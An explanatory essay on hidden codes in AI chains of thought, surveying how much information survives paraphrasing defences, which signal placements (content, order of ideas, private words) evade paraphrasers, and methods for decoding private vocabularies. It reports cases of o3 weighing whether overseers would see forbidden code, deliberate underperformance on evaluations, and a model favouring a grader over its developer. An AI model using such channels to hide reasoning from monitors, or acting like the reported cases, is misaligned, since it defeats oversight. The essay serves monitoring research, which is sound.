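Before measuring how much hidden information gets through a real paraphraser, Roger and Greenblatt checked that a hidden step could help a model at all. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give answers that matched a user's political views, which it had to infer from a short puzzle about the user's age and opinion of a president. A version that answered immediately matched the user's views 54% of the time. A version that signalled the intermediate result through its choice of opening sentence reached 80%. Randomly chosen opening sentences gave no improvement, so the gain came from the signal. Even with direct training, two of the six runs failed to learn to use the signal accurately.

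To test paraphrasing, the researchers built the strongest schemes they could for hiding messages, instead of relying on what a model had learned. Two schemes adapted the watermarks that developers can hide in AI-written text, and four relied on instructions to a model. In each test, a program hid a random message in an answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded it, and another program tried to recover the message. The questions included open-ended requests and algebra problems.

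Roger and Greenblatt estimated the capacity from the share of messages that survived completely. For messages of n bits, of which a fraction f arrive intact, the formula is:

C = n − f log2(1/f) − (1 − f) log2((2^n − 1)/(1 − f))

A 30-bit message that survives paraphrasing 8% of the time averages about 2 bits per answer. A low average can therefore mean that most answers convey nothing and a few convey the whole message.

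Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that most damaged answer quality got more than 1 bit through. The best defence combined a penalty for suspicious-looking answers with a paraphraser that could see the question and kept only what was relevant to it.

A 600-byte note in the memo proposal contains about 100 words, which could in principle carry 1,660 bits. At this rate of 3 bits per kilobyte, it could carry only 1.8 bits, enough to choose between three or four options. But 1,000 such memos could carry 1,800 bits, about as much information as 300 to 360 words of ordinary English. A model working on a long task could pass itself a short hidden message this way if it could read all 600 kilobytes and combine the faint signals.

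A hidden calculation is harder because each step needs the previous result immediately. Recording which of five cups hides a ball takes log2 5, or about 2.3 bits, so one memo would be too small on average, but recording whether a switch is on or off takes 1 bit, which would fit.

The 3-bit figure measures steganographic messaging, so in one respect it overstates how well a model could hide its reasoning. The programs received the message in advance and could call language models as often as they liked, and Schulz and colleagues found that hiding a known message is much easier than reasoning in hidden form. But the figure is not an upper limit, because capacity is the maximum over all possible codes and Roger and Greenblatt tried six. They also deliberately left out schemes designed to exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses, so a model that had learned those weaknesses might do better.

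### Rewording a model's own reasoning

If models depend on hidden signals in their reasoning, rewording that reasoning should make them less accurate. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model, which could not see the question, reworded the beginning of each chain of thought, and the first model continued from there. The researchers left the end for the first model to write because the last steps usually state the answer, and a paraphrase would repeat it.

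Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every task, no matter how much of the reasoning was reworded. But the reasoning had provided little benefit that a code could explain. It averaged four sentences and raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on algebra problems, but by less than 5 on every other task. The model also predated the heavy training on final answers that might encourage a code.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a more demanding test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that had been through such training. Researchers collected 10,000 of its correct chains of thought on mathematics problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then trained two copies of the base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, one on the original texts and the other on the paraphrases. Training one model to imitate another's output is called distillation. If the original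 texts contained a useful code and the paraphraser had destroyed it, the copy trained on the paraphrases should have done worse.

The two copies were almost equally accurate on the MATH benchmark. Copies trained to write no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the model needed the content of the reasoning as well as the extra positions for computation. Weaker base models scored much lower overall, but using paraphrased texts instead of the originals made little difference to them either.

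Rewording text while a model is still reasoning can disrupt its reasoning, because the new text is unfamiliar, and distillation avoids this problem. In Anthropic's exploratory tests, asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks reduced accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

The researchers also tried deleting words at random. Removing 5% of them slightly reduced the distilled model's accuracy, and removing 20% reduced it much more. The losses were about the same for original and paraphrased text, so they show that damaged text is harder to learn from but are not evidence of a code.

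Anthropic repeated the distillation test for Claude Opus 4.6, using 11,000 mathematics transcripts and a paraphraser that copied fewer long passages. The two copies performed very similarly on the AIME 2025 competition. Anthropic tested a version of the model from before the end of training, reasoning that a code would probably emerge gradually and that most of the reinforcement learning was already complete. It later ran the test on Claude Mythos Preview, and both copies scored about 86%, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of that model's system card.

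These results make it unlikely that the models needed a fragile code to do mathematics. They are weaker evidence about other tasks. Mythos 5 wrote its least readable reasoning while solving a card puzzle, which a mathematics test would not cover. A model that used a code on one problem in a thousand would score almost the same without it. A code might also have helped the original model learn good methods during reinforcement learning, and the distilled copy could then learn those methods from the paraphrases without the code.

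### Six planted signals

Equal scores could also mean that the paraphraser left the code in place. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, tested this by planting signals whose presence they could check. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to summarise loan applications while secretly indicating the applicant's nationality, and separately to approve or reject an application from the summary. The data was artificial, with nationality determining the correct decision and the applicant's finances predicting it only about 70% of the time. A score above that therefore meant that the signal had got through.

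The researchers tried two paraphrasers. The mild one followed instructions adapted from Anthropic's 2025 test. The aggressive one was told to disrupt every possible hidden channel while keeping the meaning. The table gives the share of correct decisions for six signals, each tested separately. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Where the signal was | No paraphrasing | Mild paraphraser | Aggressive paraphraser |
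|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first signal | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second signal | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice of words | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Grammar | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Content, first signal | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Content, second signal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only the grammatical signal. The aggressive one weakened all four signals in formatting and language but barely affected the two in the content. After aggressive paraphrasing, the reader decoded the word-choice signal correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, probably because the paraphraser often replaced one signal word with the other. A reader that expected this could reverse its decisions and be right 62% of the time, so some information can survive even when accuracy is below chance.

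The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the summaries. A language model compared 600 of them with their paraphrases and judged that 16% of the paraphrases had lost or changed important content, versus about 3% for the mild paraphraser. In one case, annual expenses became monthly expenses with the same figure, a twelvefold error. In another, 12 years became "a decade and a half".

To measure the consequences, Anwar and colleagues gave 2,000 summaries without hidden signals to a model trained on ordinary summaries. After aggressive paraphrasing, its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%. The paraphraser had often blurred the high expenses and other unfavourable details that justified a rejection.

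Either result of a distillation test is therefore ambiguous. Equal scores could mean that there was no code or that a code survived paraphrasing. A lower score after paraphrasing could mean that the paraphraser broke a code or damaged ordinary reasoning.

The loan experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but it does not measure how often paraphrasing would fail against a code that developed in training. Such a code might be less regular and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also allow more choice about what to mention than most mathematical reasoning, which is what Anthropic tested. Anthropic's negative results are therefore still useful evidence, particularly against codes in grammar or punctuation.

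### Information in the choice and order of ideas

Mathematical reasoning does give a model some choice of content, such as which method to try first, which example to use and when to check its work. A model can do five independent checks in 5! = 120 orders, so its choice of order could convey up to log2 120, or 6.9 bits. That is nearly four times what a 600-byte memo could carry at 3 bits per kilobyte. A paraphraser that reworded every sentence but kept the order of the checks would leave all 6.9 bits in place.

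Experiments in 2026 tested signals of this general kind in chains of thought, with the information hidden in patterns in the high-level reasoning steps rather than in particular words. Across four model families and two kinds of reasoning task, these signals survived strong paraphrasing more reliably than keyword-based signals did, and the reasoning remained as useful for solving the task.

As a defence, the researchers proposed a paraphraser that takes reasoning strategy into account as well as wording, and it closed much of the channel. But changing the strategy can alter the reasoning itself. Swapping two checks may be harmless, while moving a proof step ahead of a result it depends on can break the proof. The researchers also planted the signals deliberately, so their experiments show that ideas can carry a message past a paraphraser, but not that ordinary training would lead a model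 to use them this way.

Roger and Greenblatt had anticipated part of the problem. A paraphraser might recognise that an unusual example could carry information but be unable to think of an equally good replacement. Their extreme case is a large prime number in a cryptographic program. The choice of prime could encode a message, and a weak model might not be able to produce another suitable one. A paraphraser might also suspect that the order of two operations in a program is a signal, but not understand the program well enough to know whether it can safely swap them.

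One remedy is to restrict the model's choices before paraphrasing. A separate evaluator could penalise a model for using an obscure example where a standard one would do, or for choosing its own prime number instead of one from a common library. The same approach would work for variable names and other arbitrary choices, though the evaluator would also add readability pressure.

### Whether a private language is immune

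According to the memo proposal, any foreign language in the memos would be "immune to the paraphraser". Whether that is right depends on how the paraphraser handles words it can't interpret.

In its private vocabulary, the café calculation reads, "Lantern the tables, brindle. Husk, corvid. Lantern again, tansy." A cautious paraphraser might treat the odd words as names and write, "Apply lantern to the tables to get brindle. Then husk gives corvid, and a second lantern gives tansy." This changes the sentences but keeps all the private words, so a model that relied on them could probably continue its calculation.

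Roger and Greenblatt saw this happen with invented acronyms. The paraphraser couldn't always tell a made-up acronym from a real one, and changing a real one would have spoiled the answer. Their simple estimate of how much gets through assumes that the paraphraser and the decoder each notice an n-bit message independently with probability q. The message gets through if the decoder notices it and the paraphraser does not, so the average is about nq(1 − q) bits. With a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, 2.7 bits per answer would still get through on average. A penalty for suspicious text caught the most blatant acronyms. When the researchers made the scheme avoid suspicious-looking answers, it still got an average of 2 bits through.

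A paraphraser might instead replace the unknown words with guesses, such as "Light the tables with a streaked lamp. Peel the crow." This would remove the words that stood for 24 and 19. If the calculation depended on them, the model would probably give a wrong answer or have to restart the calculation. The coin-flip model in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* lost most of its advantage over guessing when the researchers fixed its first code letter.

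In an intermediate case, a paraphraser might replace "lantern" with "lamp" every time it appears. The model might still connect "lamp" with multiplication, either because the two words are close in ordinary meaning or because the pattern of use is unchanged. To break the code reliably, the paraphraser would have to vary the replacement from one occurrence to the next.

A private vocabulary therefore survives a paraphraser that copies unknown words, but one that replaces them inconsistently can disrupt it. The prediction that a private language will survive paraphrasing is more plausible if the language gives private meanings to whole statements, as in the earlier example about triangles, though nobody has shown that the memo design would produce such a language.

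#### A fall in accuracy as a warning

When paraphrasing breaks a code that a model needs, the model's accuracy falls, which can reveal that the code exists even to people who cannot read it. But they need to know how much accuracy would have fallen without a code. One way to find out is to use the same paraphraser on a comparable model known to reason in plain text.

Suppose both models solve 80% of a set of problems. After paraphrasing, the control model solves 76% and the suspect model 60%. The control's drop accounts for 4 of the 20 points the suspect model lost, and the other 16 need a different explanation. The suspect model may be using a private code, or it may write in an unusually compressed style that the paraphraser misunderstands but a person with the right background could follow.

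Unchanged accuracy after paraphrasing is weaker evidence that there is no code, because accuracy also stays the same when the paraphraser copies the code. A monitor could still see the odd words in that case. If the signal were in the choice of ideas, accuracy would not fall and the text would not look strange.

Anwar and colleagues propose comparing two readers of the same text. One is the model that wrote it, and the other is a trusted model of similar ability that has not learned any code. They measure how much the text improves each reader's performance and calculate:

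gap = 1 − (improvement for the trusted model / improvement for the writer)

A gap of 0 means that the text helps the writer and the trusted model equally, and a gap of 1 means that it helps only the writer. In a test on coin-flip reasoning from a model trained to use four private code words, the text improved the writer's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the trusted model's by about 4, a gap of 0.92. Nobody needs to know the code to use this method, but a less capable trusted model can produce a gap even when the text contains nothing hidden.

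The same kind of comparison, run on the planted loan signals without any paraphrasing, revealed all six, including the two that survived both paraphrasers. The model trained on each signal beat a model trained on ordinary summaries by at least 27 percentage points. One of the larger gaps was partly due to a difference in writing style. When the researchers had the trusted model first restate those summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%.

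The researchers also used the gap to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to paraphrase the coin-flip reasoning. They rewarded it for narrowing the gap and penalised it whenever the paraphrase changed the writer's answer. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the text more useful to the trusted model. In effect, it had learned to translate the private words instead of deleting them. The result is promising, but the code had only four words, and each stood for one of two states.

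### Training with the paraphraser in place

The memo proposal uses the paraphraser at every step during training, which Schulz thinks should limit language drift. If the paraphraser cannot interpret a text, it will probably garble it, and the model will get a worse score. Training then favours language that the paraphraser can interpret.

The same training process can favour codes that survive paraphrasing. Suppose a model marks a useful intermediate result in two ways, through its choice of synonym and through the order of two checks. The paraphraser changes the synonym but keeps the order. Only the order can then help the later steps and improve the score, so training reinforces that code. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that a paraphraser exists.

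In their tests, Roger and Greenblatt assumed that developers would finish training the model before training a paraphraser against it, so the model could not adapt to the defence. If developers instead put a fixed paraphraser in the training loop, the model adapts to it.

Schulz suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model goes into use. If performance holds up, that gives some assurance that the deployed model is not relying on a code. If training without one leads to encoded reasoning, developers could train with one paraphraser and deploy with another that is as different as possible, in the hope that a code suited to the first would fail with the second. This might well defeat a code in the wording, but a code in the content could survive both paraphrasers, since both would be designed to preserve content.

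The first plan gives up the protection against drift during training. The second keeps some of that protection but depends on the two paraphrasers having different blind spots. Two models trained on similar data by the same company might have many of the same ones.

#### Choosing a paraphraser of the right strength

Roger and Greenblatt wanted the paraphraser to be weaker than the model it checks, so that they could trust it not to recognise a hidden message and pass it on. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword answers from GPT-4. The experiments on invented languages lend this caution some support, because similar models shared associations that people lacked, and these could help a code survive paraphrasing.

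A paraphraser that is too weak to follow difficult reasoning may copy passages unchanged, leaving any code in them intact, or simplify them and lose steps that the model needs. Fewer paraphrasers could be suitable as models improve, especially if the strongest model that developers trust falls far behind the strongest they use. Paraphrasing is easier than solving a problem from scratch, so a paraphraser can still work if it is moderately weaker than the model whose reasoning it rewrites.

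### The cost to performance

In Roger and Greenblatt's tests on algebra problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases of GPT-4's solutions kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote itself. The judge compared the apparent quality of the written solutions and ignored whether the final answers were correct. The paraphrases also scored better than solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from scratch after seeing GPT-4's final answer, so the paraphraser was preserving useful content from GPT-4's reasoning.

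On open-ended requests, the score fell by 8% even when the answers contained no hidden message. The quality of some of these answers depends on their exact wording, and any paraphraser would struggle to improve a poem or a carefully edited paragraph.

Rewording can also remove phrases that help a model reason. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that paraphrased reasoning contained fewer expressions of doubt and led to less accurate answers. Remarks such as "wait, that can't be right" often come just before a model corrects a mistake, and a paraphraser that makes hesitant reasoning sound confident removes these cues. In a paraphrase test, the resulting drop in accuracy could easily be mistaken for evidence of a hidden code, even though the phrases have their ordinary meaning. Instructing the paraphraser to preserve uncertainty might avoid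 some of this drop.

Paraphrasing adds little to the price but much more to the waiting time. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output would raise the cost by about 5%. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4, so producing and paraphrasing the text would take about 50% longer than producing it alone. The two steps can't run in parallel to avoid this delay if the model must wait for each paraphrased paragraph before writing the next.

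## Recovering the meaning of a private language from context

Paraphrasing can disrupt a code that nobody understands, but it doesn't reveal what the code was for. That requires deciphering the text, and the main evidence is how the model uses it. If a word helps a model solve problems by carrying an intermediate result, the model must write it in some situations and not in others, and its later steps must depend on it.

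Anyone who has enough of the text and knows which problems the model was solving and what it did next can look for these regularities. In the café calculation, "brindle" stands for 24. In other problems, it should appear wherever 24 comes up, and the next step should make sense if the number was 24.

The pattern could be harder to see if a word's meaning changed with its position. If "husk" meant "subtract" on odd-numbered lines and "add" on even-numbered ones, its overall uses would show only a loose connection with arithmetic, and a reader would have to sort them by line number to separate the two meanings. A private language is easier to decode than this because its words have stable meanings.

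### Four memos and an unknown word

Suppose a model writes a memo for each problem it solves, and a reader keeps finding the word "husk". The reader considers three meanings, "subtract", "broken" and "check the last result", and makes these assumptions:

- If it means "subtract", it appears in 80% of memos on problems that need subtraction and 10% of other memos.
- If it means "broken", it appears in 80% of memos on problems about broken things and 10% of other memos.
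- If it means "check", it appears in 20% of memos on any subject.

The three meanings start out equally likely. After each memo, the reader applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each meaning by how likely that meaning made the observation, then rescaling so the three probabilities add up to 100%.

| Problem | "Husk" in the memo? | Subtract | Broken | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any memo | | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
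| Varnishing the sound chairs when 5 of 24 are broken | Yes | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Change from a 20-euro note | Yes | 84.2% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Broken cups in six crates, four in each | No | 92.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Years between two dates | Yes | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

We can't tell from the café memo whether the word means "subtract" or "broken", because the problem involves both. The word's absence from the memo about cups is evidence against "broken", since a word with that meaning would probably have appeared there.

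The 98.3% applies only if the right meaning is on the list. "What is left over" fits all four memos as well as "subtract" does. To tell them apart, the reader would need a different kind of problem, such as a division with a remainder. A longer list also needs more evidence. Choosing among 10,000 equally likely meanings takes 13.3 bits, and whether a word appears in a memo gives at most one bit, so the reader would need at least 14 memos. The neighbouring words and the word's position would give more information per memo.

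### What readers have made of o3's vocabulary

So far, researchers have interpreted the odd words in deployed models mostly by reading them in context. Bronson Schoen described his conclusions on the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, and *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) summarised them for Chinese readers. This secondhand account contains at least one probable mishearing. It gives the model's term for whatever scores its work as "the greater", which is almost certainly "the grader".

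"Craft" has the clearest meaning. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its reply to the user in another, and it uses "craft" to mean composing the content of the reply, as in "let's craft message to final". This is narrower than the verb's ordinary meaning. The capitalised "Myself" seems to mean the particular copy of the model that is running.

"Illusions" is less consistent. Sometimes it seems to mean creating a false appearance, but the phrase "disclaimer illusions" can also appear in the middle of a mathematics problem, unrelated to the text around it. Schoen estimates that the odd words have close to their ordinary English meaning about a third of the time, and that their meaning is too vague to determine in the other two thirds.

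The article does not explain "vantage", but its meaning can be guessed from a passage of reasoning published by OpenAI. The model has been told not to write code and is considering whether anyone would notice if it did. It reasons that "they can inspect vantage of conversation" and would therefore see the code it ran. Here "vantage" could mean "record" or "view", and one passage is not enough to tell which. The same passage contains "parted of conversation", where "parted" is probably just a corrupted form of "part".

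Other words have a recognisable meaning only in some places. In one passage, developers' instructions "overshadow" the user's because they rank higher, so the word means roughly "override". Elsewhere the model writes "They may test overshadow", which has no obvious interpretation. "Marinade" is even harder to interpret. In one test of deliberate underperformance, 100 of its 114 uses were in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade", so a reader can learn little more from those 100 uses than from one.

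OpenAI had more success with "watchers" and "scoreboard", sorting each use by whether it referred to something inside or outside the test's story. It could also compare the model's reasoning with its actions. The model searched its environment for a grader more often as its explicit reasoning about reward increased.

Changing one feature of a situation gives stronger evidence of what a word means than reading alone. In one test, OpenAI told the model in some runs that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in others that scoring below it would. The model's remarks about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform. A researcher could study an unknown word the same way, by checking which changes to the problem make it appear or disappear.

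### Replacing the word

The substitution test for "fünf" would also work for "husk". If "husk" means "subtract", replacing it with "subtract" should leave the model's later steps intact, while replacing it with "check" should disrupt them. The letters in the coin-flip experiment were an easy case because a person could guess their meaning from a few lines and confirm the guess by changing a letter.

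Outsiders cannot run this test on o3, because OpenAI shows them only summaries of its reasoning and does not let them suppress chosen words in it. Testing GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public, would not help, because Schoen and colleagues did not find the odd vocabulary in that model.

One forum user added some of o3's odd words to a request for a sudoku puzzle. The model carried out the request as if the words were not there. When the user instead added random words such as "glitch" and "quantum", o3 commented on them, and they influenced its answer. The user suggested that the odd words might be meaningless padding that slightly changes the model's internal state.

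Another user repeated the test with the random words and got a much weaker reaction. Chatbots also often receive stray text and learn to ignore it. A summary can also leave out a remark from the full reasoning. The padding theory does not fit all the published passages, since "overshadow" sometimes has a recognisable meaning and appears in different grammatical forms. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the words do in o3's own reasoning.

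A controlled experiment by Apollo Research suggests a better approach. According to Techno 之王, the researchers told a model that the grader preferred one action and OpenAI another, then swapped the preferences. The model's behaviour followed the grader's preference both times and barely responded to OpenAI's. A researcher could repeat the experiment with "the watchers" in place of "the grader". If the model responded the same way, that would be good evidence that the two terms meant the same thing to it.

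### Reading the network's internal state

A model may still represent the English meaning internally when it writes something else. Researchers can look for that meaning with the logit lens, which, as *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) explains, converts the internal state at each layer back into the model's vocabulary to show which word ranks highest.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested the method on the 80-layer model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They fine-tuned it on about 85,500 examples to reason in the rot13 cipher and answer in English. They then asked it 50 questions that required two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where America's first woman in space was born, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California before answering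 Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly, and its encoded reasoning named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

The logit lens often showed the English word the model was writing in cipher. It worked best in the later layers, peaking around layer 58. For a question about the US president in 1905, the words recovered from that layer began roughly "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". Roosevelt, New York and Albany followed in the right places.

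Fang and Marks turned these fragments into readable text in three steps:

1. They took the most likely word at each position and dropped repetitions.
2. A small model, Llama-8B, reconstructed a paragraph from the result.
3. A larger model, Llama-70B, compared the paragraph with the true reasoning and rated their similarity from 0 to 10.

Paragraphs based on layer 58 scored much higher than those based on layer 40. Averaging over nearby layers barely helped, but keeping only the words the lens ranked highly greatly improved the score.

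Another method located mentions of a person in the encoded reasoning without needing to recover whole words. The researchers recorded the model's internal state as it read a name such as "Sally Ride" in English, then looked for similar states during the encoded reasoning. The similarity peaked where the encoded text mentioned that person, most clearly around layer 20.

Neither method requires knowing the cipher, but Fang and Marks used the true translation to determine that layer 58 worked best. Someone facing an unknown code would have to choose a layer another way, perhaps by checking which one produced the most coherent text.

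The model was also unusually well suited to this method. Every rot13 word has an exact English equivalent, and the researchers taught the cipher through light fine-tuning that may have left the original English representations largely intact. Fang and Marks point out that reinforcement learning could produce a more complex code and internal states less closely tied to English. A private word with no English equivalent would be especially hard to interpret, because the logit lens can only translate internal states into the model's existing vocabulary. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most leading models.

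### Matching the beliefs that messages produce

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied agents that exchanged vectors of numbers instead of words. The researchers had records of agents playing a game with each other and of people playing the same game, but no examples of an agent's message paired with its English translation. They treated two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world.

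Let x_a be what the speaker sees and x_b what the listener sees. A message z gives the listener the belief

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

which is a probability for each thing the speaker might be seeing. The mismatch between an agent's message z and an English phrase z′ is

q(z, z′) = E[KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))]

KL measures how far the second belief is from the first, and E averages over the situations in which the two messages are likely to occur. The translation is the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

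Matching beliefs can give a different translation from matching actions. Suppose one language names every shape, and another has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but "few" might happen to make the listener pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues prioritized accuracy because they wanted people to understand the agents, and a safety monitor would need to prioritize accuracy too.

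They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch is at most D, an ideal listener loses at most √(2D) on average by using the translation chosen this way. A mismatch of 0.005 therefore means an average loss of at most 0.1. At a mismatch of 0.5, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because it is the full range of rewards.

Matching beliefs worked well for naming colours but poorly in a game in which two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. The researchers used nearly 400 games between people to build a simulated human listener, which had to choose which of two situations a message came from. It was right 77% of the time with human messages and 57% with translated agent messages, where guessing would give 50%. When agent messages were instead translated into the phrase people used most often in the same situations, it was right 45% of the time.

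The same principle could apply to a model reasoning alone, with its later steps as the listener. A researcher would replace "husk" with each possible translation and measure how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. This method suits chains of thought better than the car game because a word can recur exactly, while two message vectors are rarely identical.

### Translation without parallel texts

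In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used methods developed for human languages to translate languages invented by AI agents. One agent described a picture in six symbols chosen from a set of 64, and another had to pick it out from ten pictures. The researchers then trained a translation system on the agents' messages and a separate collection of English picture captions, without pairing messages with captions.

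The translations usually captured the main objects in a picture but missed finer details. Average BLEU scores ranged from 6.1 to 9.2 out of 100, depending on how the researchers chose the other pictures, while messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. The trained agents' scores are low, but Levy and colleagues report only 5.65 for Chinese, so much of the shortfall may come from the method and the many ways people can describe a picture. But captions are a narrower kind of text than reasoning, and the translation system was set up for messages that all described images.

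In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) develop a theory of when such translation can succeed. They wanted to know whether people might one day translate sperm whale calls. The theory assumes a model that can estimate how plausible an English text is, and the method picks the translator whose output is most plausible overall. For example, GPT-3 gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than a thousand times the probability of the same sentence with "father", though both are grammatical.

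In an example with three Welsh sentences and four English ones about which sea animals eat which, the pattern of relations between the words is enough to translate them without a dictionary. "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, as "eat" does in every English one. "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does the same. The word that accompanies "siarc" elsewhere must then be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for the remaining Welsh word.

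For a language of this kind, in which each sentence links two concepts, they prove that with high probability the share of mistranslated sentences is at most on the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of concepts in English, r is the number in the unknown language, and d is the average number of relations per concept. m is the number of sentences available, and α, from 0 to 1, measures how much the two languages agree about the world. The second term shrinks as the reader collects more sentences, and if α is halved, the reader needs four times as many to keep the term the same. The first term does not depend on m, because more text will not separate two concepts that take part in the same pattern of relations. A language with more relations per concept has fewer such ties, so in this theory richer languages are easier to translate.

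Levy and colleagues found signs of the opposite, in that larger vocabularies and less predictable messages tended to go with worse translations. The two results may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Extra words help a translator only if they reveal more relations between concepts. If the agents use more symbols for the same few things, the translator has more to learn from the same amount of evidence.

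Goldwasser and colleagues also consider languages with no assumed grammar, for which the amount of text required grows in proportion to the length of the dictionary in bits. A dictionary of 50 private words, each standing for one of 10,000 English words, takes about 50 × 13.3 = 665 bits. A dictionary of 5,000 whole statements, each standing for one of a million possible meanings, takes about 100,000 bits. Other things being equal, the second code would need about 150 times as much text.

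The theory makes several assumptions that a model's private language might break. Every private text must have its own distinct translation, the correct translator must be among those considered, and the samples must all come from one unchanging language. The theory covers how much text is enough in principle, but not whether a computer could find the translation in a reasonable time. The experiments used small artificial languages, one of them with only nine concepts.

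A reader of chains of thought has an advantage over a whale researcher, because the reader knows what problem the model was solving and can often check the answer. This provides some of the common ground that the theory assumes is scarce. Each possible translation has to be both plausible English and a sensible step towards that answer.

### Asking the model

A model that uses a private word might be able to explain what it means. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises work by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim that tests this idea. The researchers froze a model's weights and trained only the numbers representing one invented word, a neologism. In an early experiment, the training examples were requests containing the new word, followed by very short, one-sentence replies, so the word came to mean something like "terse".

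The researchers asked the model, Google's small Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms, and one of its suggestions was "lack", which at first looked like a failure. But when they asked for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied with little more than the ingredients and the word "Repeat". Explicitly asking for one sentence did not produce the same clipped style. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, though less drastically.

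The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the models treat it as equivalent to the original word, although people would not. They tested the models' explanations by putting them back into a prompt and checking whether the explanations produced the same behaviour as the original word. This check also matters for deciphering reasoning, because a person might reject a correct definition that looks absurd or accept a wrong one that reads well. Gemma could also describe learned words in full sentences, but the researchers do not yet know when such descriptions are reliable.

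o3 has been less helpful. According to Techno 之王, if a user asks the model in conversation why it keeps saying "illusions", it denies having used the word. Schoen's explanation is that the reasoning and the conversation are separate channels for the model. A forum user who showed o3 five of its odd words and asked what special meanings they might have also learned nothing useful.

These failures do not show that the words are meaningless. If the model cannot see its earlier reasoning when it replies, it cannot check how it used the word. Training may also have given "illusions" a special meaning only in the reasoning channel. In the neologism research, by contrast, the model learned the invented words in ordinary requests and explained them in the same setting. A fairer test would show o3 a full passage of its reasoning, ask for a translation, and check the translation by substitution.

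### Where context runs out

Context is a poor guide if a word's meaning changes. After the four memos about "husk", the word is 72 times as likely to mean "subtract" as "check". Suppose further training then changes its meaning to "check". Each new memo that uses the word with no subtraction and nothing broken only doubles the odds of "check" over "subtract". The reader would need seven such memos before "check" became the more likely meaning, and would misread the word until then. Sorting memos by training stage would reduce the error but leave less text for each stage.

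OpenAI found that the meanings of some terms in o3's reasoning changed within a single training run. A dictionary of one model's terms may also be useless for another model. When Levy and colleagues repeated their training from different random starting points, each pair of agents developed its own language.

Rare words are also hard to decipher because they may appear in too few contexts. Techno 之王 reports that one evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview by the UK AI Security Institute produced about 100 million tokens of reasoning. A word that appeared once every 10,000 tokens would occur 10,000 times in that text, which is plenty, but a word the model used only when planning something dangerous might occur once or never. People also cannot read that much text, and the institute had the model help mark the important passages. If the model failed to mark a passage in its private language, people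 who read only the marked passages would not see it.

Text that looks innocent poses a more basic problem, because nobody has a reason to decode it. The translation method in Goldwasser and colleagues' theory would not help, since it selects the most plausible English translation, which for a sensible paragraph about geraniums is the paragraph itself. A reader would first need some other sign of hidden content, such as the text helping the model that wrote it much more than it helped a trusted model.

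Readers may also be unable to follow the reasoning even when it contains no code. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They gave two much smaller models progressively longer portions of each correct chain and recorded how often these could finish the problem.

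More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but its reasoning ranked eleventh out of 12 for usefulness. There were clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first for usefulness despite being the third most accurate, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third for usefulness. Both write long chains of thought, and longer reasoning generally helped more.

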